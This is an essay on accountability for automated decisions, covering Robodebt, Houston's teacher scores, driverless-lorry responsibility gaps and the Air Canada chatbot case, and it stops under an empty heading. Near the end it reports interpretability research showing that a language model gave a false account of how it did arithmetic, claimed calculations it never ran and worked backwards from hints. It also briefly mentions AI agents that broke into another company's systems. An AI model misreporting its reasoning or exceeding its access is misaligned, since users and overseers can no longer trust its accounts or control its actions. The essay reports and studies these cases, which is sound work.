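In 2014, before Robodebt began, lawyers for the Department of Social Services advised that the government would need new legislation to raise debts by averaging. The government went ahead without any, as The New Daily's *Robodebt royal commission summary* (2023) recounts. After a public outcry in 2017, officials sought no outside legal opinion. A government lawyer later said they had felt pressured to write heavily qualified advice, which officials then used to justify the scheme. In 2018 the department received advice that would have been disastrous for Robodebt, and left it in draft.

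Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first-tier members rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important first-tier decisions and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. Evidently neither had been happening reliably, so someone who received a demand could easily have been unaware that others had already won.

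The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into Robodebt in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation (summarised in Kate Chaney, *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

The scheme began to collapse in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was not valid. In 2020 it settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) records.

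A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, then examined Robodebt and reported in July 2023. Commissioner Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). She was dismayed that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner's office and the office that coordinates government legal services had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme.

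### Whether officials understood the rule

Everyone involved could understand division by 26, and at least some officials also knew about the legal problem. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, was helping to prepare a submission to Cabinet. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports the NACC's finding that Mark Withnell, one of the department's general managers, intentionally misled Social Services officials during that work although he knew of the 2014 advice.

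The evidence about Morrison, who initiated the scheme when he was social services minister, is less clear. In 2026 the NACC found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It said he failed to realise that advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC's findings cleared him of the royal commission's allegation that he had misled Cabinet. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two inquiries, because the NACC heard its 39 witnesses in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises that decision.

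The Ombudsman had an explanation of Robodebt's arithmetic, but he also needed honest answers from the department about the scheme's legal basis and history. A supporter of the inspection thesis could count him among the people who most needed to understand the scheme and did not, but a better explanation of the arithmetic would not have given him those answers. Robodebt therefore shows that people can fully understand how a system works and still fail to hold anyone accountable for it.

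The simplicity of Robodebt's rule did give critics a very strong argument against the scheme. A tribunal member could see from one person's payslips that averaging had produced a false debt, whereas an expert with privileged access could not reproduce a single Houston score. Even so, for more than four years Robodebt's critics lacked the power to stop it.

The consequences for officials have been slow and fairly mild. Holmes referred six people to the NACC in a sealed chapter. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported that the NACC decided in 2024 not to investigate them, partly because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and because it had no power to impose sanctions. Five of the six were also referred to the Australian Public Service Commission, which can impose sanctions. That commission later found that twelve current and former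 officials had broken the public service's code of conduct.

The NACC eventually investigated. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution. The investigation meets Bovens's definition of accountability, but it came more than a decade after the first legal warning, and de Somerville called the decision not to seek criminal charges "grossly disappointing".

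### Inscrutability as a choice

In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that people are wrong to blame technology when nobody can account for a system, because someone chose to build it for a purpose and decided it was good enough to use. Outsiders can therefore understand it from its goals and design, or from its inputs, outputs and effects, even if they cannot follow each step. Kroll calls it malpractice if the people in charge never worked out whether the system was fit for its purpose. He wants them to publish their assumptions and explain why they think the system is adequate. He does not think that a right to individual explanations solves the problem.

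Houston fits this account well. The district chose a supplier that would not reveal its code and chose not to audit the results. It could have written an independent audit into the contract or bought a different system.

Kroll also describes how safety engineers, before they build anything, write down properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control always moves the right part of the wing. An obvious property for a debt scheme is that a person who has reported all her earnings correctly owes nothing. Testing Robodebt on one such person, with six months of work and six months of unemployment, would have shown that its averaging rule violated this property.

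Kroll's argument is weaker when he claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. He concedes that the mechanisms of systems that learn from data are generally difficult to understand, but responds that developers can experiment on the systems, collect more data or choose another design. Developers often can, but if nobody can read the only accurate method available, the choice may be between an opaque system and no system at all. Kroll argues more convincingly that whoever decides to use the opaque system must still answer for that decision.

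### Proving that the agency followed a fixed rule

Smith thought Houston had to give up either the secret scores or the dismissals that relied on them. Cryptography offers a partial way to keep both. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed that an agency could prove it had applied one fixed rule to everyone, which they call procedural regularity, without revealing the rule. This requires a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

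A commitment works like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but only its owner can open. It uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string or recover a file from its string. Before hashing the file, the agency adds a long random number to it so that nobody can identify the contents by testing likely guesses.

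A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and chooses whether to swap them. He then shows them to her, and she says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still does not know which ball is which colour.

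Mathematicians have found ways to give proofs of this kind about computer programs. Houston could have used them as follows:

1. Before scoring anyone, SAS fixes its program P, picks a random number r, and publishes the string c = H(P, r).
2. The district fixes the test data D, picks another random number s, and publishes d = H(D, s).
3. SAS runs the program on the data and sends each teacher her score, y.
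4. SAS also sends her a proof that a program matching c, run on data matching d, gives her the score y.
5. She checks the proof with software that her union or anyone else can supply.

SAS could not secretly use a different program for a teacher it wanted to mark down, because the proof would fail. If the case went to court, a judge could order SAS to hand over P and r, then check that they produce the published string. Although each score depends on everyone else's data, a teacher can check the calculation without seeing that data. Producing the proofs takes much more computing than running the program, but a school district only has to score its teachers once a year.

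The proof would not have settled the whole complaint. Smith said an accurate score required a correct calculation by the vendor's own method, the right data, and properly tested and maintained software. The proof establishes the first. It also shows that SAS used the data the district had committed to, but it would still succeed if a clerk had assigned a pupil to the wrong teacher. It would also succeed if the program contained a bug, because it shows only that SAS ran that program.

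The proof also cannot show that the rule is a good one. The Australian government could have committed to the averaging rule in 2015 and sent every recipient a valid proof that it had divided their annual earnings by 26. The woman who owed nothing would still have received a demand for A$5,200. Cryptographers can also prove that a secret program has a particular property, such as ignoring a person's race, but someone first has to decide which properties matter.

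### Records that a reviewer can use

Cobbe and colleagues propose "reviewability", in which organisations keep records at every stage for outside reviewers to examine. Robodebt shows why the records should begin before anyone writes the software. The most damaging document in the case was legal advice from 2014, which would not have appeared in any record of the software's calculations. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that incomplete records can lead a reviewer to look for the problem in the wrong place. A reviewer who had seen only the 2017 advice could easily have concluded that the scheme had a respectable legal basis.

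But Robodebt had plenty of records. The government gave the royal commission more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Legal privilege and Cabinet confidentiality had protected much of the crucial evidence until then, and a reviewer with fewer powers might never have seen it.

Several of Holmes's recommendations address this weakness. She wanted Cabinet ministers considering a new policy proposal to receive any legal advice on whether it needs legislation. She also recommended stronger powers for the Ombudsman to obtain information, and a legal duty on officials to help him. For automated decisions, she recommended a clear way to seek review, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

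Reviewability is therefore more useful against a bad rule than a cryptographic proof is, since the records may contain evidence that the rule is bad. But the records don't include a standard for judging the rule, so even a reviewer with perfect records of Houston's appraisal system would have to decide how reliable a score should be before someone can lose her job over it.

### Public reasons

The woman in the averaging example can reasonably ask why the government is entitled to treat her that way. It owes her an answer, and a true account of how it calculated her debt would not provide one. The philosopher John Rawls held that a democratic state should justify its power, at least on fundamental matters, by reasons that citizens with different religions and moral outlooks could reasonably accept. He called these public reasons.

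Jocelyn Maclure applies this idea to automated decisions in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021). He argues that the law should oblige organisations to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. To the double-standard argument, which holds that human minds are opaque too, he replies that public officials work in institutions that require written reasons, hear appeals and let colleagues correct one another, rather than deciding as isolated minds. Robodebt weakens this reply, since Australia had such institutions and they failed for years. But it doesn't refute the reply, because a court and a royal commission eventually established the truth without examining the inner workings of anyone's brain.

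Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that those in power owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the people they make decisions about. He thinks reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine that the people with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. Citizens cannot do this when officials are unable to explain the computer systems they rely on.

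Lazar's argument is a better guide to what was missing in Australia than an individual right to explanation is. Even a perfectly clear explanation of one woman's debt would not have told her that government lawyers had advised against the whole method. Citizens needed to know that to judge whether the department had the authority to send any of the demands.

One objection to Lazar's requirement is that the state sometimes has good reason for secrecy. If a tax office published how it chooses whom to audit, cheats would adjust their returns to avoid an audit. The requirement can allow for this if the office publishes its legal authority, its general criteria and its error rates, and shows the exact rule to a court or an independent auditor. If the office also published a cryptographic commitment to the rule, the auditor could confirm that the office had not changed the rule since.

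It is harder to say how good a public reason has to be. The Australian government wanted to recover overpaid benefits and Houston wanted effective teachers, and almost every citizen could accept those aims. The state has to justify its method too, or both systems would have passed. For Robodebt, the government would have had to show that averaging was lawful and usually gave the right debt, and it could have shown neither. Houston had some evidence that its scores tracked teachers' effects on test results. But Smith's very lenient constitutional test did not require the district to show that this evidence justified trying to remove 85 per cent of the teachers with the lowest scores.

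A system can sometimes meet this standard without readable software. If Houston had tested the scores openly and found that they reliably identified bad teaching, it could have offered those results as a public reason while keeping the code secret. Each teacher would still have needed some way to check her own score.

Australia has not yet written these duties into a general law. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức, describes a bill that the independent MP Chaney introduced in September 2026. Agencies would have to tell people when an automated system had made a decision, explain the basis for it and guarantee a right to review. The article also describes the tool the government uses to set the level of home care for older people. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who meet them are not allowed to correct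 it. The bill would let an older person challenge her own assessment. But the Robodebt tribunal could cancel individual debts, and the government still continued to apply the averaging rule. A reviewer therefore also needs the power to stop an agency from using a faulty rule on everyone else.

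## A driverless lorry that kills a pedestrian

Officials in Houston and Canberra chose the rules that harmed people, so it was at least clear whom to question. It is less clear when a machine has learned its rules from experience and then does something that nobody chose or expected. In that case, philosophers disagree about whether anyone has to answer for the harm. Much of their argument starts from an ordinary road accident.

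In *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Suppose the driver was sober and alert, his brakes worked, and the child ran out from behind a parked van. Williams uses the case to illustrate agent-regret, which is sorrow at what happened together with a wish to have played no part in it. Most people would expect the driver to feel this, and to face the child's parents if they asked to see him.

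A haulage company sends out a driverless lorry steered by a neural network, and on a foggy evening it kills a pedestrian. The company had maintained the lorry properly and used it as the manufacturer specified. The engineers had tested it thoroughly, but none of them can say why it failed to brake. The pedestrian's family wants to know who will answer for the death.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

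The worry that nobody can goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that go on learning while people use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes. If it behaves otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible.
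3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or prevent some of the things it does.
4. The machine is not a responsible agent either.
5. So nobody can justly hold anyone responsible for those things.

A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. For the third premise, Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually keep average waiting times as short as possible, but it could not have predicted this wait. Because the lift learns by trial and error, its errors are part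 of how it works, not a defect like the one in the exploding candle.

Matthias thinks opacity makes the problem worse, because people can read and correct the rules in an older expert system but not those in a neural network. He doubts that society will give up such machines, so he expects the gap to widen.

The third premise is true of particular events but much less true of kinds of events. Suppose the haulage company's 10,000 lorries each cover 100,000 kilometres a year, a billion kilometres in total, and trials suggest that they will kill about three people per billion kilometres. The company should then expect about three deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of a year without any is only about 5 per cent. The company does not know who will die or what the network will get wrong, but it can hardly claim that a death was unforeseeable.

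Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call a version of this the most obvious reply to the argument: whoever uses a predictably unpredictable machine is responsible for the harm it does. They also give the usual answer, that refusing to use such machines would throw away their benefits. If human drivers would have killed five people over the same distance, the company may have been right to run the lorries, but it still has to give the family that reason. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning of its dangers. He calls this a different point, though it may be most of what matters to the family.

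Vallor and Vierkant also reject the first premise in its strict form. The psychological evidence on human reasons suggests that people often lack full knowledge and control of their own conduct, yet others still hold them responsible. If such gaps removed responsibility, people would not be responsible for much of what they do.

### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He is concerned with answerability, not blame. On his account, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Neither condition requires fault, so he calls this strict moral answerability, building on an idea from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. The lorry driver meets both conditions because his lorry hit the child and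 everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting people. He therefore owes the parents an answer even though he did nothing wrong.

The driver's answer can be short. He might say that he was paying attention, could not have stopped in time, and is sorry. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents this answer even if they already know that he took due care, because they are entitled to hear it from him. A witness could describe the accident equally well but would not owe them an account.

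Answering is therefore different from explaining how the harm came about, and Kiener says it does not require a detailed or sophisticated report. An engineer who cannot say why the network failed to brake can still tell the family what her job was, which conditions she tested, what worried her and what she will now change. She might lie about any of this, but a court could check her account against test reports, records of earlier near misses, and emails in which staff discussed whether the lorry was ready for fog.

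Strict answerability also differs from strict liability. Under strict liability, a court can order someone to pay, or even convict her, however careful she was. Someone who is strictly answerable has to respond, but she can still escape blame by showing that she took proper care.

Kiener's argument for this view starts from John Gardner's claim that a reason persists when someone fails to do what it requires. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to do the next best thing, which might be to take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. The lorry driver likewise had a reason to protect pedestrians, but a child has died. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family and add to the harm. Answering their questions avoids this, so it is at least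 part of the next best thing he can do.

The step from the father to the driver is doubtful, because the driver, unlike the father, did what he had reason to do. If his obligation was to drive carefully, he met it completely and has nothing to make up for. Kiener accepts that the driver met his obligation, and relies on the gap between what the precautions were meant to achieve and what happened, but it is not obvious that this gap creates a duty. Kiener calls the argument an inference to the best explanation, not a knockdown proof, and on those terms it is fairly persuasive. A passer-by who shrugged at the accident would be cold, but the parents could not demand that he account for himself. They can demand this of the driver, and the most natural explanation of the difference is his causal role.

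Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable for the death. As Kiener reports his view, people are answerable for what reflects their judgement. A harmful action reflects someone's judgement if, looking back, they still endorse their reason for it or can see how to decide better next time. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child, and since he drove faultlessly, he has no better decision to make next time.

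This is partly a dispute about a word, since Shoemaker could agree that the driver should speak to the parents. But the choice of view affects who has to act first. A company that followed Shoemaker could decline to answer until somebody showed that its judgement had played a part in the death, for example by finding the minutes of a meeting where managers accepted a known problem with fog. On Kiener's view, the company has to answer first, and the family may learn about the meeting from its answer. Kiener's rule is better when the company holds nearly all the evidence.

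### Too many people to ask

Many people would have to answer for the driverless lorry. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and users. They all share a general duty to guard against collisions, and each has more specific duties. For example, engineers must build in fail-safes, and users must keep the vehicle within its prescribed limits.

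He tests his first condition, that a person must have caused the harm, on Carol, who designs a vehicle's software, and Dan, who operates the vehicle. In the first case, a fault in Carol's system and an unlucky choice of settings by Dan both make the vehicle speed up, and either alone would have caused the crash. Both must answer in full, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible. In the second case, Dan's settings cause the crash, and only he must answer for it, even though a malfunction in Carol's backup system would have crashed the vehicle if his settings had not. In the third, Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the fog briefly clears, and Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres, and both people must answer for it.

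| What happened | Crash without Dan's part? | Crash without Carol's part? | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts operated, and either was enough | Yes | Yes | Dan and Carol |
| Dan's part operated, and Carol's would have replaced it | Yes | Yes | Dan |
| Both parts operated, and the crash needed both | No | No | Dan and Carol |

To distinguish the first two cases, an investigator would need a record of what happened inside the lorry, such as a log showing whether the backup system ever took control. Rerunning the journey with one part removed would not distinguish them, because the lorry would crash every time. So deciding who must answer for an accident can require some knowledge of the mechanism, even though the answer itself need not explain the accident. Here the log would be enough, even if nobody could interpret the network.

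In the third case, Carol and Dan each contributed only partly. Kiener holds that a person either is answerable or is not, so even a tiny contribution makes someone answerable. Those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and the family may reasonably approach them first.

Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma. With so many contributors, nobody has the means to make them all answer, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could step forward and take responsibility, which would give others permission to hold her to it. Critics object that a person cannot create responsibility just by announcing it, but Kiener can now reply that the volunteer was already answerable before she stepped forward.

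Few may volunteer if they expect a lawsuit. A more dependable rule would license driverless lorries only if a named company agreed beforehand to answer for every collision. The choice of company would not be arbitrary, since it would have accepted the role and would earn money from it. The company could then demand answers from its engineers and suppliers, who know more about their parts of the lorry than the pedestrian's family could find out.

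Some critics will say that the gap was always the lack of someone to blame, and that strict answerability does not fill it. Kiener replies that a lack is only a gap if people need what is missing. We don't see a gap in the fact that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets. He doubts that people who had a fair and workable way to get answers would also need blame, although an inquiry might still find someone who deserved it. This is the least convincing part of his case, because some bereaved families want answers mainly to find out whom to blame, and philosophical argument cannot settle whether they would be content without blame.

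### Whether the family needs a technical explanation

Kiener separates answering from explaining, whereas Coeckelbergh supports explainable AI because people need it to answer those affected by a machine. He discusses a real case in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software appears to have detected her but wrongly dismissed her as a false positive, meaning something the car didn't need to avoid. Those who might be responsible include the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the user of the car, the pedestrian and the state of Arizona. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things", because a crash may come from a sensor, the software or a poor connection between them, and each may have a long history involving several companies. He also questions whether society should automate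 decisions so fast that people always ask "Why?" too late.

The victim's family could ask why the lorry didn't brake and why the company sent it out in fog. The first question needs a technical explanation, which may never be complete if nobody can understand the network. The second needs the managers' reasons, if they had any. Coeckelbergh's argument is strong for the first question, but to answer the second, the company mainly needs to know how the lorry had performed in fog and what its managers concluded from the results.

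People can also take responsibility for a machine without understanding it. *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (Peters, 2024) replies to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who had argued that scientists cannot take full responsibility for tools whose workings they cannot grasp. Peters points out that parents commonly have to take responsibility for a three-year-old, whose brain is more opaque than any existing AI. He thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably by accepted procedures. Demanding full understanding would risk excusing the companies that build opaque systems. The comparison with parents is limited, because in some countries parents must pay by law only if they supervised the child badly. Even by that standard, the haulage company would have to show how it had supervised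 its lorries.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends a position between these. It argues that what matters is the ability to explain decisions, which a person can have even when she uses an opaque system, provided the system does not largely replace her judgement. The driverless lorry does not meet that condition, because no person decides whether to brake. People can explain only the earlier decisions about building it, testing it and letting it onto the road.

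### Blame and compensation

The family may want to know who was at fault, and they may also need money, especially if they depended on the dead person's wages. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who owes compensation require different information, and that answering one question does not settle the other.

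To blame an engineer, the family needs to know what she knew, what she should have known and whether she took reasonable care. If nobody can find the fault in the network, it is hard to show that she should have noticed it. But she may have been reckless to release a network that she knew she could not check. Evidence of carelessness or recklessness would come mostly from her records and her colleagues.

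To get compensation, the family has to show what they lost and that the lorry caused it. Opacity becomes a serious obstacle only if the law also makes them prove a defect in the software. Britain avoided this with the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the insurer to compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This means the family can be paid before anyone knows why the lorry did not brake, and the insurer, which can afford experts, investigates the cause.

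A Canadian case shows that a tribunal may need to know very little about a machine. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He flew and then applied, but the airline refused because its policy, set out elsewhere on the same website, did not allow claims after travel.

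Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

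Nobody studied how the chatbot had produced its answer, and Air Canada did not even tell the tribunal what kind of system it was. Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation and the airline's published policy were enough to decide the case. The case therefore supports the non-necessity thesis, though it was an easy one. The sum was small, the correct answer was in writing, and a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave wrong information, whereas the agents OpenAI had to answer for in 2026 broke into another company's systems. A court could not compare the lorry's actions with a page of correct answers, so a claim that its engineers had been careless would need much more evidence about their testing.

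### Machines that take questions

Air Canada's chatbot could answer questions, but it answered one wrongly. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) proposes designing some machines to be better at answering people. He defines technological answerability as the capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond accordingly. He has robotic assistants and personal AI programs in mind rather than lorries.

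Tigard wants to reduce what John Danaher calls the severance problem. Danaher argues that to live meaningful lives, people need a significant connection between what they do and what happens to them, and that automation cuts that connection. Tigard thinks that unexplained behaviour by everyday devices does the same on a smaller scale. Coeckelbergh thinks a puzzled user should get her answer from a human being. Tigard replies that people deal with the devices every day but rarely meet the developers, so it would help if the devices could respond directly.

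He grants that machines do not have reasons as people do, and he does not insist that anyone should hold them responsible. He also considers the objection that such machines might deceive their users and so cut them off even further. This objection is serious, because Air Canada's chatbot did recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it, yet Moffatt would have been better off with a machine that sent him to the airline's staff.

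Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built a prototype chatbot that does refer people to staff. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "mediator agent" that mediates between an organisation and someone with a complaint about an automated decision. It came out of the Making Systems Answer project, which, according to the university's Bayes Centre, aimed to find new ways to bridge responsibility gaps in health, finance and government.

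Their example is a real patient, Kathryn, who has endometriosis and was receiving opioids in hospital. A staff member told her, without explanation, that she would get no more. She later discovered that an automated system had given her a high risk score for addiction because it had counted opioids prescribed for her sick dogs. It was hard to know whom to ask, because the hospital had bought the system from another company, which received its data from the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers.

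The mediator agent would take Kathryn through three stages:

1. **Explanation.** It tells her what information the decision used and lets her correct it. If it does not know something, it asks the right person in the organisation.
2. **Action update.** If she disputes the information, the organisation checks it and changes the decision where possible.
3. **Remedy.** She can ask for redress, such as money or a promise to change the system so that it does not harm others in the same way.

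The prototype matches what she types to a list of expected requests, such as "how did you calculate my risk score?" When she says the prescriptions are wrong, it connects her to a person. In the demonstration, the hospital checks the records and restarts her treatment, and she accepts its offer of a remedy.

This works without anyone understanding the scoring model, because the fault was in the data. But the demonstration is scripted so that the hospital behaves well. A real hospital might reject the correction or offer too little, and it would be judging its own case, so the patient would still need an independent forum. The agent would be less useful to the pedestrian's family because there is no decision left to reverse, though it might find the right engineer for them to question.

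The project also ran four focus groups with members of the public and professionals. Participants found answerability useful in some settings but not in all. To trust an automated system, they often wanted to know what the organisation would do in future and how the system reflected the organisation's values. An explanation of a past output provides neither. The public and the professionals also disagreed about what counts as harm. If the professionals who set up the mediator agent do not regard something as harm, the agent may have nothing to offer a person who complains about it. Four focus groups are too few to show how common these views are, but they are a good way to discover questions that designers had not anticipated.

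### Answers from people who have nothing to lose

Vallor and Vierkant, who both worked on the Edinburgh project, think that better answers will not be enough. They argue that people hold one another responsible partly to make one another more responsible. They compare being responsible to mountain biking, because doing either well takes continual practice. When people cause harm, their own shame and the victim's anger give them a motive to do better, whether or not they can explain their mistake. This works only if they are vulnerable to the victim's reaction. A machine feels no shame, and the people behind it are often too far from the victim for the victim's anger to affect them. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

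They support the claim with three versions of a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician makes the mistake and cannot explain why, even in hindsight, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it. In the second, the patient sends his results to an autonomous system, and a team of medical and technical staff occasionally checks samples of its diagnoses. None of them has met him, and it is unclear which of them owes him an answer. In the third, a doctor invented and built the same kind of system and runs it alone. She may be just as unable to explain the diagnosis, but she clearly must answer for it.

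The system is equally opaque in the last two versions, but one has a team behind it and the other a single doctor. This comparison is good support for the non-necessity thesis, since it suggests that no one person is answerable in the team's case because the work is divided among many people, not because nobody understands the machine.

A haulage company could satisfy a carelessly written licensing rule by sending the bereaved family a spokesperson who has no power to change anything. Vallor and Vierkant describe a similar problem with an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years earlier, she could have telephoned the operations department and argued his case. Automated systems now make the arrangements, and she can do little more than direct him to an app. His shouting may hurt her, but it will not improve anything, because she did not cause his problem and cannot fix it.

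The theory has weaknesses. Its clinician is imaginary, and a real one might respond to an angry patient by becoming defensive and ordering unnecessary tests. Companies are also vulnerable, since they can lose customers, insurance cover and their licence after a fatal crash. Moffatt got his money even though the airline felt no remorse. But Vallor and Vierkant are probably right that a fine alone would not satisfy people after a grave harm, and they acknowledge that the gap existed in bureaucracies and corporations long before AI. They do not yet have a solution, but one partial remedy would be to require the company to send the family a representative who has the power to take the lorries off the road.

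### Explanations that shift the blame

Explanations can also lead people to blame the wrong party. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that people may come to see a system that explains itself as an agent they can blame, and so overlook its developers. They also warn that explanations may make the people affected seem to have had more control than they did. Suppose the company never tested the lorry on people crossing in fog, and after the death the lorry produces the message "pedestrian entered the road away from a crossing". The message may be true, but it makes the death sound like the pedestrian's fault and leaves out the lack of testing. Lima and colleagues worry that designers could deliberately use machines and victims as scapegoats, and they call for binding regulation to prevent this.

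A company can also shift responsibility by playing down what its software does. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit that the families of dead patients brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and never made coverage decisions.

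Outsiders could test that defence without knowing how nH Predict works. If the tool was only a guide, the people who made the decisions should be able to give their reasons for each refusal, and the records should show that they departed from its predictions when a patient's condition called for it. If they almost never departed from its predictions, it would be hard to believe that they were making the decisions.

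## Language models that explain their own answers

UnitedHealth's staff can give reasons for refusing care, and a court can compare those reasons with the records. A language model can also give fluent reasons, within seconds, for almost anything it writes, but it is much less clear what anyone should compare them with. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared a model's explanation of how it added two numbers with the computation that had produced the answer.

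### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method inside the model, in which two calculations ran in parallel. One produced a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other found only the last digit, using a memorised result that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

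There is good evidence that the memorised result affected Claude's output. Claude used the same pattern for 6 and 9 when it completed the date in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for 9 and 9, the date changed from 1995 to 1998.

The researchers think the mismatch comes from training. Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic, so there was no reason for the two to agree. People who confabulate similarly explain their conduct with a plausible theory.

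Questioning the model would not have exposed the false explanation. The school method gives the right answer to every sum, so each further sum that Claude got right would have been consistent with its explanation. Even a mistake might not have helped, because someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model whose estimate was ten too low.

The difference between the model's explanation and its actual method doesn't matter to a user who only wants the sum, but it could matter to one deciding how far to trust the model. The school method works for numbers of any length, while combining a rough estimate with a last digit might fail on long ones. A user who believed the explanation would not expect such failures.

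The same technique can also confirm an explanation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning included the square root of 64 as a step, and the researchers found that step inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the suggested number.

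Anthropic admits that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. The finding about the square root is firmer than the one about the cosine, because the model could have calculated the cosine in the part the researchers could not see. It also took a person a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

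### Hints that change an answer

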